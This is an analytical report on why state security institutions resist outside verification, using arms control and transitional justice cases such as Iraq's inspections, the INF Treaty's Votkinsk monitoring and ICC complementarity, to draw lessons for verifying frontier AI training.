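# External verification where a state's security institutions oppose it: lessons from arms control and transitional justice for frontier AI

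## What outside verification is and who inside a state can refuse it

External verification means that a foreign, international or otherwise independent body checks whether a state or company keeps a commitment. American and Russian inspectors have counted the warheads on each other's missiles under arms control treaties, and foreign investigators have asked armies to account for killings in civil wars. Such checks bring outsiders close to what a country's security institutions normally keep secret. These institutions include the armed forces, intelligence services, police and the agencies that run sensitive weapons or nuclear programmes. They often object, and sometimes their objection is enough to stop the check. Outside checks on the most advanced AI systems would probably meet similar objections, so these earlier cases are a reasonable place to start.

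A United Nations expert panel (2007) described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The panel left the final judgement to governments. An international body may have the mandate to verify, but a treaty's member states decide whether one of them has broken it, and they have to do so without certainty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of former nuclear negotiators, treats "sufficient confidence" as a political standard that shifts with the stakes and with relations between the parties.

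Some verification needs no permission. Satellites photograph missile silos, and sensors detect traces of a nuclear test from far away. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means, and the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1972, on missile defences and on missile launchers, relied on them alone for verification. An army can try to hide things from satellites, but it can't refuse to be observed. An inspection is a visit to a site, or direct access to equipment, records or people, to gather evidence for verification, so somebody has to grant access. Mayhew and colleagues describe several forms. Inspectors may arrive at short notice at a declared base to compare what is there with the data the host has provided, or come by appointment to watch a missile being destroyed. They may permanently monitor what leaves a factory. In a challenge inspection,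 they go to a place where no forbidden item is supposed to be.

An audit is a structured examination of an organisation's records, systems and practices against a stated standard. An accountability regime is broader than verification or an audit, and consists of the rules and bodies through which a state or its officials must answer for what they do. Verification can contribute to such a regime. *Verification*, an entry by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, includes informing or triggering a compliance process among the functions in its definition. This is part of the reason officials care so much about what inspectors write down.

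Most of the relevant experience comes from two fields, arms control and transitional justice. In arms control, states agree to limit weapons, or their testing and deployment. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims governments have in doing so (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and shows that governments often pursue several at once, so an officer who suspects the other side of seeking an advantage may be right. Transitional justice is the range of processes a society uses to deal with large-scale past abuses. The UN definition, reproduced in UNRIC's *What is Transitional Justice for the United Nations?*, includes prosecutions, reparations, truth-seeking and the vetting of officials, with "differing levels of international involvement (or none at all)".

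Three organisations come up repeatedly in this report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses technical measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses or misuse nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declare relevant facilities and agree to routine visits to them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has no police force and depends on states to hand over suspects and evidence.

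### Three meanings of acceptance

When a newspaper reports that a state "has accepted inspections", it may mean legal consent, practical cooperation or domestic legitimacy. Legal consent means that the state has bound itself under international law, and usually under its own law too. States give this consent to the IAEA, for example, by concluding a safeguards agreement. Practical cooperation means that the people who control a site let inspectors in, produce records and answer questions. Domestic legitimacy is the belief among a country's public and officials that the inspecting body has the right to do what it does there.

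Suppose two fictional neighbours, Merovia and Tarsia, agree to scrap their medium-range missiles. Merovia's parliament gives full legal consent by ratifying a treaty that lets Tarsian inspectors enter any missile depot at two days' notice. The first team finds the road closed for repairs and waits at the gate for three days before the commander shows it an empty hangar. A new defence minister then orders the depots to open, and the visits go smoothly for two years. Meanwhile, most Merovians come to see the inspectors as spies, and an opposition party that campaigns on expelling them wins the election and does so. The inspections at first had legal consent but not the cooperation of those running the depots. Under the new minister they had both, but they lacked legitimacy with the public.

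People may also be willing to cooperate when their state has not legally consented. In a third country, whose government has signed no agreement, people living beside a depot that has leaked rocket fuel might welcome foreign inspectors, but the inspectors would have no right to come. States have also cooperated without full legal consent. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, yet as Mayhew and colleagues recount, each side agreed to observe its terms as long as the other did. That arrangement collapsed in the mid-1980s as relations worsened.

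Each kind of acceptance leaves different evidence. Anyone can look up whether a state has ratified an agreement, but cooperation can be observed only at the site. Whether verification is seen as legitimate becomes clear mostly when the government changes or something goes wrong, and by then it is late to start building that legitimacy.

### The two-level game

Putnam's model in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) helps explain why a government would sign an agreement that its own army won't carry out. In the model, a national leader negotiates at two tables. Foreign negotiators sit at the first (Level I), and the legislators, agencies, interest groups and political advisers whose support the leader needs at home sit at the second (Level II). A move that is sensible at one table may be ruinous at the other. The negotiators whom Mayhew and colleagues consulted describe a similar situation,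 reporting that divisions within a delegation's own side are often as numerous as those between the sides.

Ratification links the tables. Putnam defines it as any decision at home, formal or informal, that is necessary to endorse or implement the deal. A parliamentary vote counts, as does a trade union's decision to go along with an austerity programme. By the same reasoning, a general's decision to open a base also counts. The process does not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution gave the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

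Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's *win-set*. Both sides must ratify the same text, so they can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap. He speaks of winning "the necessary majority", but security matters often involve veto holders, people or institutions whose refusal is enough, in law or in practice, to stop an inspection. Where there are several veto holders, the win-set shrinks to the terms they would all accept.

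Go back to the time when Merovia and Tarsia were still bargaining, and let the only open issue be the number of inspections per year that each will host. Tarsia wants many and Merovia wants few. Four actors can block the deal:

| Veto holder | Fewest visits it accepts | Most visits it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tarsia's senate | 6 | no limit |
| Tarsia's weapons laboratories | 0 | 20 |
| Merovia's foreign ministry | 0 | 15 |
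| Merovia's general staff | 0 | 10 |

Tarsia's win-set runs from 6 to 20, and Merovia's from 0 to 10. They overlap from 6 to 10, so there are five possible treaties. In general, a deal on a single issue exists if the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum, here 6 and 10. Merovia's foreign ministry, with its limit of 15, has no effect on the outcome because the general staff sets the ceiling at 10. An extra veto holder can therefore never widen the range.

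If the general staff lowers its limit to 8, a treaty with 6, 7 or 8 visits is still possible, but the options Tarsia liked best are gone. A stubborn army at home is therefore useful to a negotiator, who can truthfully say that he would love to agree to ten visits but could never get the generals to accept them. If the general staff then lowers its limit to 5, no treaty is possible, even if both governments want one.

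The United States and the Soviet Union began the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 by discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the two countries could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which each could monitor without entering the other's territory.

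The limits in the table can also change. Veto holders compare a proposed deal with having no deal, and those who lose little from failure can be strict. If the finance ministry pays for the arms race while the general staff gets the new missiles, the general staff's low limit isn't surprising. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) makes a related observation about present-day great powers, whose leaders have not considered the consequences of failing to agree serious enough to worry them. A concession can move a limit, but on Putnam's account its value depends on whom it wins over. Trade benefits for Merovia as a whole may have no effect, whereas an offer to let Merovian officers visit Tarsian bases first might raise the general staff's limit from 5 to 7, which would make the treaty possible again.

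Negotiators seldom have the information in the table. Each has a reason to understate what his own side would accept, and Putnam found that those at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals. So Merovia's president may sign for 9 visits in good faith and learn afterwards that the general staff will accept no more than 8. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which the leader meant to keep the agreement but cannot. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish from deliberate cheating, since a leader who wants to cheat can always blame the army. A president who dislikes the treaty can also block it himself by declining to conclude it, even if every general would accept it.

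Putnam's model was built mainly on economic summits, and part of it may not carry over to military negotiations and inspections. At Bonn, factions inside Germany, Japan and the United States privately wanted what foreigners were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped them win. Putnam expected such persuasion to be rarer in political and military talks, and he thought pressure from an adversary was more likely to produce a backlash. He also counted the SALT negotiations among the cases where people at home differ mainly over how much to risk a breakdown in talks, so that hawks simply make agreement harder. The model's account of domestic vetoes still applies, but the claim that outsiders can find silent allies inside the other state needs evidence in each case.

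### Four moments at which a security institution can say no

People inside a state can first refuse verification when the agreement is due to be signed. Refusal at this stage is easy and often invisible, because the army objects to the president in private and the agreement is never signed. Putnam notes that the expectation of rejection at home can end talks without any formal decision. The objectors need not oppose the deal on its merits. Weisiger suggests that a Russian official who wanted to revive arms control would have to overcome colleagues who prefer to save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine.

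Ratification comes next. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Security institutions rarely have a vote in such a body, but their testimony can sway people who do. Delaying a treaty may be as effective as defeating it. States finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and much of its worldwide network of sensors is running, but the treaty has never entered into force. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the on-site inspections it provides for therefore cannot take place.

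Once a treaty grants a right of access, somebody has to write the rules for implementing it. Treaties tend to state the right in a few lines and leave the rest to other documents. The IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* includes protocols and "subsidiary arrangements" beneath the main agreements, and the inspection protocol to START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ran to 74 pages. These texts settle which places inspectors can enter and what equipment can be brought in, and the people who know enough to draft them mostly work for the institutions under inspection. The host will probably insist on certifying any sensor that comes near a warhead, which gives its technical agencies a veto that no parliament voted on. A refusal at this stage can look like diligence. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how inspectors could confirm that an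 object contained weapons-grade plutonium without seeing secret data. The effort lost political momentum with technical questions still open, including how inspectors could trust the equipment.

The last chance to refuse is during the visit itself. The United Nations panel describes the short-notice inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention as available anytime and anywhere, without a right of refusal. It is more cautious about the IAEA's special inspections of undeclared sites, which in practice need the state's consent. Even inspectors with an undisputed right of access must arrive before the evidence is gone and be free to take samples, read documents and interview staff, so a commander can defeat a visit without refusing it, by delaying the inspectors or restricting their work. A state can also change its law after consenting, as Iran did in 2025 when it made inspectors' access depend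 on its Supreme National Security Council.

Refusing inspectors at the gate is usually the most conspicuous of the four forms of refusal, and the most likely to count as a violation. An institution that expects to lose there has good reason to object earlier, over the text of the agreement or the rules. Its concerns are often real, since access that proves compliance can also reveal information an adversary could exploit. Former negotiators advise raising any non-negotiable limits openly before anyone signs.

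### What there would be to check in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company produces it in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. This process gradually adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, so the weights are a target for theft.

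Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the training run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government could promise to declare every run above a set threshold, and an outside body could try to check whether it kept that promise.

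The chips are in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power and cooling. Like a missile base, a large data centre is a fixed site that satellites can find and an inspector could visit. But a satellite image doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one.

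## Why security institutions object to foreign inspectors

If a state's general staff accepts no more than ten inspections a year, the other side may not know why. The generals may expect the inspectors to spy, and some may fear prosecution. They may object to any outsider examining the army's affairs, or they may be hiding a prohibited missile. Each motive calls for a different remedy. For example, covering a warhead during an inspection can protect secrets about its design, but it won't reassure an officer who fears being indicted.

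### Four motives and how to tell them apart

An inspector who enters a depot to look for banned missiles also sees the thickness of the doors, the guards' routine and the nearby radar. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how this knowledge could help the visiting state attack the base, and how an inspection team may include spies who recruit informants or help organise a coup. An army worried about espionage and targeting should object selectively. It will argue about the inspectors' instruments and about access to buildings that hold unrelated secrets, but it should welcome any method that establishes compliance and reveals nothing else. Its resistance should ease when relations with the other state improve.

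Officers who fear prosecution will resist interviews and requests for documents, but they may not object to inspectors counting missiles. An officer who ordered killings ten years ago may have no military secret left to protect, but logbooks, personnel files and his former subordinates can all incriminate him. Resistance should be strongest in the units that took part in the killings, and an amnesty or a promise of trial at home should soften it.

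An institution may also be defending its autonomy. Inspections expose waste, broken equipment and padded budgets, and they give civilian ministers a source of information that the army doesn't control. Officers with this motive would probably object to their own parliament's auditors much as they object to foreign inspectors, and they might drop their objections if they could run the visits themselves.

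An army hiding a violation needs to keep inspectors away from particular places at particular times. It will ask for delays and use them to move evidence. It also has a reason to reject any method that would detect the violation, however well that method protects its other secrets.

The Tarsians could offer a method that removes the harm the generals complain of without changing the chance of detection. If the generals say that Tarsian inspectors would spy, Tarsia can propose inspectors from a neutral country. Honest generals have a reason to accept that cheating generals lack, but their responses may still be hard to interpret. Honest generals may refuse because they expect Tarsian agents to get into the neutral team, and cheating generals may accept in principle and then argue about the details for years. Motives also combine. Where the same office guards a leader's life and hides his weapons,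 its resistance to inspectors fits both explanations, and observers can't distinguish between them by watching the resistance alone.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms are expensive, so two rivals should be able to save money by agreeing to the settlement an arms race would have produced. The usual explanation for their failure is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, and they try to explain why states so often refuse.

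In the model, two states divide a disputed good worth 1 in every period, with no fixed end. Let Tarsia be the state that monitors (A in the paper) and Merovia the state that might arm (B). In each period, Tarsia either takes a costly action, such as war or counter-arming, which ends the game, or offers Merovia a share. Merovia decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can also pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, both states learn of it at once, and Merovia can demand more from then on. If it fails, Tarsia may not notice the attempt.

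Without a deal, Merovia keeps trying to arm, and Tarsia either puts up with this or responds with force or an arms race. Merovia also stays closed to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out in their proofs that it does so because openness would weaken it in a fight, not to conceal the attempt, which Tarsia expects anyway.

In a deal, Merovia refrains from arming and Tarsia makes more generous offers in return. If either catches the other cheating, the deal ends. Suppose first that Tarsia relies on satellites and spies alone. Such a deal is possible if and only if

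δ[λ + τc(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

where

- δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this period's;
- λ is the chance that one attempt to arm succeeds;
- τc is the chance that Tarsia detects a failed attempt while Merovia is closed to monitoring;
- k is what the attempt costs Merovia;
- WnB is Merovia's payoff from conflict once it has newly armed;
- VpA and VpB are the payoffs to Tarsia and Merovia if the deal collapses and punishment follows;
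- S is the surplus from keeping the deal, equal to 1/(1−δ) − VpA − VpB.

The term 1/(1−δ) is the value of the disputed good over all periods, so S is what remains after each side gets what it would have had without the deal. This remainder is the most Tarsia can offer Merovia for good behaviour. The left side of the inequality is what Merovia can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

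Suppose, using invented values, that δ is 0.9, which makes the good worth 10 in total. If the deal collapses, Tarsia gets 5.6 and Merovia gets 3, so S is 10 − 5.6 − 3 = 1.4. An attempt to arm reduces Merovia's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and a newly armed Merovia would get 7 from conflict. Tarsia detects a failed attempt with probability 0.1. Merovia therefore forfeits its reward with probability 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. The left side is 0.9 × 0.28 × 1.4 ≈ 0.35 and the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.62, so Merovia gains by cheating. Tarsia can work this out too, so there is no deal. A deal would require the probability of detection to rise from 0.1 to about 0.37.

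Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, so for a deal with monitoring, Coe and Vaynman keep the same inequality but replace τc with τo, the higher chance when Merovia is open. If inspectors learned only whether Merovia was arming, some level of access short of perfect would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

But inspectors do learn other things, and Tarsia may do better in a conflict as a result. Let WoA be Tarsia's payoff from conflict while Merovia is open, and VcB Merovia's payoff when it is closed and has no deal (3 in the example). The punishment payoffs in the original inequality change to reflect what the inspectors have learned, and the deal must also satisfy

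1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1−λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The left side adds up what the two states could get by walking away. Tarsia could attack while Merovia is still open, and Merovia could expel the inspectors and then arm. The 1 is the current period's good, which they have already divided. If the sum is greater than the total value of the good, no division can keep both states in the deal.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Conflict payoffs (Tarsia, Merovia) | Merovia's loss and gain from cheating | Value of walking away (limit 10) | Deal? |
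|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0.1 | 5.6, 3.0 | 0.35, 0.62 | does not apply | no |
| Full access, no leaks | 0.9 | 5.6, 3.0 | 1.16, 0.62 | 9.36 | yes |
| Full access, serious leaks | 0.9 | 6.5, 2.4 | 0.91, 0.73 | 10.17 | no |
| Limited access, minor leaks | 0.5 | 5.8, 2.9 | 0.70, 0.64 | 9.54 | yes |

When inspectors have full access and leaks are serious, inspections still deter Merovia from cheating. The deal fails because Tarsia would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so Merovia won't admit inspectors. Limited access misses half of all failed attempts but still supports an agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension between proving compliance and guarding secrets the transparency–security trade-off. It is the reason for managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits.

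### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled most of the rest. The resolution placed the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains. Iraq had to declare what it had, the inspectors checked the declarations, and the Council then decided whether to lift economic sanctions.

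Saddam Hussein seems to have assumed that inspectors would make a few visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2010). But a second resolution, in October 1991, required Iraq to accept permanent monitoring, and Iraq refused for two years, for reasons other than espionage. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, the regime objected that the monitoring had no end date, and it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions.

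Iraq often delayed inspectors at a site for an hour or two while staff "cleansed" it. The Foreign Service Journal notes that Saddam risked little more than continued sanctions and limited military strikes by doing this. In the early years, Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Coe and Vaynman stress that almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved Saddam's palaces or sites connected to the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had a good reason to enter, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping him alive. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to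 coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for a well-known alternative explanation, that he obstructed inspectors to make Iran believe he still had the weapons.

Inspections in Iraq stopped in 1998. When the government offered to readmit inspectors in September 2002, it demanded that they respect Iraq's dignity, sovereignty and territorial integrity. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* interpreted this as an attempt to make the inspections worthless. A regime could have made that demand because it was hiding a laboratory or because it feared assassins. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, observed that the United States was the only member of the Security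 Council with an official policy of regime change in Iraq.

The search after the invasion found no such weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence had concluded otherwise almost entirely by presumption. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, the lack of direct evidence did not reassure analysts, and they took evasion as a sign of guilt. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam felt that the Americans must know the true state of his programmes.

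Invented numbers can illustrate the analysts' mistake. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a regime is hiding weapons. She expects a guilty regime to obstruct a palace visit 95 times in 100, and an innocent one that fears a coup to do so 80 times in 100. An obstructed visit should then raise her estimate of guilt to only about 54 per cent. If she overlooks the fear of a coup and expects an innocent regime to obstruct 10 times in 100, the same obstruction raises her estimate to about 90 per cent.

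Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that, without the trade-off, Saddam could have opened every site to the inspectors and the war would not have happened. This is hard to accept in full, since Iraq had also resisted monitoring because of sanctions and meant to rearm. The model also assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs, but by the paper's own account, American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam's regime. The most important lesson for anyone interpreting a refusal is that a state with no banned weapons may obstruct inspectors for years, as Iraq did.

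### What a visit to the site gives away

The great powers negotiated over arms throughout the 1920s and early 1930s but managed to limit only large warships. A battleship takes years to build in an open yard, so newspapers and spies could monitor construction. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscripts who return to civilian life can be called back and a factory that builds airliners can build bombers. Inspectors could have monitored both, as Allied supervisors had already done in defeated Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on such inspections, but Britain refused them.

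Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers worried most about French inspectors. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and the French might stop believing the promise if they saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines.

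Two properties of a technology help explain why warships were easier to limit than aircraft factories. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Monitors need more access to detect a violation when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the technology is used within the armed forces and across the civilian economy. The more widely it is used, the more each visit exposes that has nothing to do with the agreement. The prospects for limits are worst when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

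Long-range missiles became easier to limit over time. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted inspectors, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 limits, but missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart. Integration was low throughout, since long-range rockets have few uses besides carrying warheads and launching spacecraft.

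States banned biological weapons in 1972, but the convention has no inspection system. Disease agents are microscopic, and much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. As biotechnology spread through medicine, farming and industry, laboratory visits also came to expose valuable trade secrets. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology is confined to relatively few sites that reveal little about the rest of a country's forces, and most states accept IAEA inspectors there. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor know-how, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. AI data centres look closer to biotechnology, because the same hall can serve an army and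 a bank. This makes military use hard to distinguish from civilian use, and an inspection could expose unrelated secrets.

### The Soviet army and the case for domestic politics

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor than missiles in silos because their launchers could move at night, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American factories and stealth technology, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections altogether.

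The talks resumed in 1985 and produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty two years later. American negotiators had narrowed their inspection request to a single production facility. A sensor at its exit would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders also changed their minds. They decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly alter the balance of power.

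Coe and Vaynman write that Lewis Dunn, Nancy Gallagher, Jozef Goldblat and Allan Krass recognised the worry about espionage but considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

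If so, domestic opposition should matter much less when monitoring needs no access. The naval treaties and the 1972 agreements fit that prediction. SALT II fits it less well, because it also relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring, yet the United States never ratified it.

The INF talks fit the theory less well. Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off by what policymakers believed about it. In Moscow those beliefs changed partly because politicians stopped trusting their own officers, and domestic politics determines whose account of the danger prevails inside a government. If an army successfully exaggerates the risk of spying, the archives will look the same as if the risk were severe. The trade-off explains why generals have a respectable argument against inspectors, but whether they prevail depends on who can check that argument and who can overrule them.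 This is closer to Putnam's account of domestic bargaining than Coe and Vaynman allow. Hawks can also raise the amount of access a deal needs by disputing what counts as adequate verification.

### Fear of prosecution

Better sensors don't address an officer's fear of being put on trial. The most important rule for armed forces in that position is complementarity, under which the International Criminal Court acts only where a state is unwilling or unable to investigate and prosecute genuinely. Mahony (2015), in *If You're Not at the Table, You're on the Menu*, argues that this gives an army a selfish reason to support trials run by its own state, because the state then controls who is tried.

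Colombia is his leading example. Its Justice and Peace Law of 2005 offered members of armed groups sentences of five to eight years in exchange for truth and reparations, and the United States paid for training and equipment for the prosecutors. After seven years the process had produced 11 convictions. It concentrated on illegal armed groups and on low- and mid-ranking fighters, and largely spared politicians, businessmen and senior commanders of the state's forces. The ICC's prosecutor kept the country under examination without opening a formal investigation, but in 2013 she warned Colombia's Constitutional Court that suspended prison sentences for those most responsible would not be enough.

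Kenya's parliament refused to create a special tribunal for the violence that followed the 2007 election, and the International Criminal Court charged senior politicians. By then Kenya had to meet a higher standard to get the cases back, because once the court has opened an investigation, a state must show that it is investigating the same conduct. The judges wanted evidence of this, and Kenya offered only assurances. Uganda's government referred its own conflict to the court early. The resulting indictments isolated a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, while the Ugandan army escaped charges.

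Mahony's comparison is suggestive, but these countries also differed in other ways. In Kenya's case, the former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had given the prosecutor a list of names. A former member of the prosecutor's office told Mahony that the prosecutor had chosen to help Colombia and to press Kenya. In Uganda's case, some of the office's staff said they had passed over the army solely because its alleged crimes were not grave enough. So a clever domestic process may have protected these armies less than Mahony supposes. Even so, an army that puts its own soldiers on trial may be trying to prevent outside scrutiny rather than accepting it, and the rank of the defendants is a better guide to its motive than their number.

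Armies also have less cynical reasons to want trials. Bergsmo and Song (2015) give a tentative list of 26 reasons in *Military Self-Interest in Accountability for Core International Crimes*. Unpunished crimes weaken discipline, turn local people against the troops and supply the enemy with propaganda, and a commander who ignores them may become liable himself. The list also includes pre-empting international courts. Many of the book's contributors are lawyers, some with long military careers, and they make a stronger case that armies should see accountability as in their interest than that armies actually see it that way.

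William Lietzau, a retired US Marine colonel, doubts that outside courts deter soldiers much, noting that the ICC had spent a billion dollars over 12 years to convict two people. He trusts military discipline instead. But William Fenrick, a former Canadian officer who advised prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal, thinks an army's own courts are the wrong place to try genocide and crimes against humanity, because these crimes usually involve people near the top.

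An army's response to a proposed investigation therefore depends a lot on which officers speak for it. A general who gave criminal orders will oppose any investigation he can't control, but a captain who had no part in the crimes may welcome an independent one, because without it he shares the blame.

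## Choosing who carries out the checks

The choice of inspector can remove one objection and strengthen another, even before anyone discusses what inspectors may see. A captain who would welcome an independent investigation still has to decide whether to talk to the person conducting it. A colonel from a rival army, a United Nations official and a judge from his own capital might all ask for the same logbook, but they would pass its contents to different people. States have tried at least six arrangements, which differ mainly in who appoints the inspectors and who reads their reports.

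### The adversary's own inspectors

On 2 July 1988, a month after the INF Treaty came into force, 24 American inspectors began living at a missile plant in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals. A Soviet team arrived at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, the same day. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could keep up to 30 people at the gates of the other's plant around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

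Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, each government chose inspectors from its own citizens. The host had 20 days to reject any name on the list of resident inspectors and could later have a person removed for breaking the rules, but it could not exclude inspectors because of their nationality. The inspectors answered to their own government and needed its permission to disclose what they learned. One person from each side signed every measurement to limit disputes over facts.

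The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Inspectors weighed and measured the railcars that left the plant, and eight times a year they could pick a missile canister and have it opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent. The openings therefore deterred a production programme better than they deterred a single disguised missile. For the canisters they did not open, the inspectors relied on an X-ray scanner called CargoScan.

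Soviet inspectors had much less to find in Utah, where the plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. The United States opened it because the treaty's rights were reciprocal. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that it was the only American defence plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection. Events at each site influenced the other. In return for the discomfort of being inspected, reciprocity lets an army watch the rival's factory and retaliate if the rival mistreats its people.

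Inspection by a rival state does nothing to reassure an officer who worries about espionage, since the inspectors work for the government he expects to spy on him. The United States and the Soviet Union both responded by monitoring the inspectors they hosted. The Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit* reported that counterintelligence officers would be among the Americans receiving Soviet inspectors. Phyllis Sanders, the American team's nurse at Votkinsk, wrote that 30 people lived on about two and a half acres, had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, and often didn't get it. An officer who fears prosecution can worry less about this arrangement, because the inspectors report to a foreign government that wants to count missiles, not to a prosecutor.

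The most serious dispute at Votkinsk concerned CargoScan, the X-ray scanner. In February 1990 Soviet officials questioned its safety procedures and the storage of its tapes, and on 1 March they refused to let a railcar through it. The car sat in the American compound under constant watch until 9 March, when the plant announced that the car was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviets had denied his government its treaty rights. He asked them to open the car's canister, and they did. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart and that both governments sent experts to the plant for five days. By the end of March the scanner was running under revised procedures.

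Inspectors who work for a government can ask its foreign minister to intervene, which is probably why this took a month rather than years. The drawback is that a disagreement about X-ray safety became a dispute between superpowers.

### An international secretariat

The IAEA and the OPCW employ their own inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 international civil servants, and the IAEA's workload at some 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The head of each organisation appoints its inspectors, though a state can reject individuals. Inspectors may not take instructions from any government. Their findings go to the head of the organisation and then to a board of member states, which decides how to respond.

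A Merovian general who admits such a team is no longer admitting Tarsian officers. But some of the team may be Tarsian citizens, and any of them could be working for Tarsian intelligence. UNSCOM, whose inspection teams in Iraq were penetrated by the CIA, relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and kept paying. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it required the new commission's staff to be UN civil servants. An intelligence service can still recruit a UN employee, but it can no longer use the easiest method, which is to have its government lend an inspector it still pays.

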